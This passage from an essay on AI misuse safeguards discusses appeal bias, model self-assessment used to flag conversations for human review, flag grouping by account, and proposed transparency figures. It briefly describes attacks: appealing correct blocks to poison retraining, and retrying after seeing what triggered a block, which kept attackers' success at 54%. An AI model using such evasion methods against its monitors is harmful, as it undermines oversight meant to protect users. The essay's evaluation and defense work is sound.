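Appeals correct individual mistakes and supply examples for retraining. They are a biased sample, because people are more likely to appeal if they write the operator's language well or know that a filter was involved. The operator can measure this bias by having the same reviewers check some flags that nobody appealed. It should also check appeals before using them for training, because attackers could appeal against correct blocks to train the filter to allow the content it should block.

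### Sending doubtful cases to review

Some filters are too inaccurate to block requests but accurate enough to help people choose which conversations to review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The conversation is already in the model's memory, so this takes little extra computing, less than 2% according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

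At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The 78% is measured against the stronger classifier's flags, so the real catch rate is lower if both overlook the same conversations. That is a real possibility, since 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained Claude for this on assessments written by a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and that Claude can inherit that model's blind spots. Even so, a second detector helps find misses. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, and that it helped improve its other classifiers.

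A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but it can be acceptable for review. It is twenty times the weapons filter's rate, though the 1% is measured per conversation and the filter's rate per exchange. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the reported rates, self-assessment would flag 780 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers can start with the highest priority scores, and the flags don't interrupt users' work.

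According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also groups flags by customer every night and passes accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. This can remove most false alarms. If errors are independent, a harmless user with ten conversations a day has about a one in 9,000 chance of getting three or more flags, while someone running a scam in all ten would almost certainly get that many. But a security tester's false flags aren't independent, so grouping will also pick out honest specialists. Anthropic can reduce these false alarms by telling the system which work a customer has permission to do.

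Self-assessment did much worse as a live filter. When Anthropic tried using it to block requests, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because they could see what had triggered a block and try again. Attackers don't get that information when the review is silent, but the first harmful answer still gets out, and users can't see or contest an assessment of their conversation.

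### What would a developer have to publish?

Kaur looked at nine public reports on frontier models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. EU law already makes large online platforms publish accuracy figures for their moderation software. For outsiders to judge the error profile of an AI filter, its developer would have to publish, for each kind of harm:

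- the number of requests checked and flagged, and what happened to the flagged ones (a refusal, a weaker answer or a review)
- the share of a random sample of flags that reviewers judged harmless, with the sample size and the definition of "harmless"
- the false-positive rate per exchange, per session and per account, with the typical length of a session
- the same rates by language, product and subject, and for the worst-affected 1% of accounts
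- the number of planted harmful requests and how many the filter missed, with an upper bound if it missed none
- how many of those requests were variations on each other, and who wrote them
- the hours and methods that red-teamers used, what they found, and how the same methods did against a system known to be weak
- the number of appeals, how many succeeded and how long they took
- the date of each measurement, and any change to the threshold or the rules since then.

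A detailed list of misses could show attackers the safeguard's weak points, so the developer might give it only to an outside evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and publish the totals. Publishing false-positive figures is much less risky because honest users already run into those errors every day.
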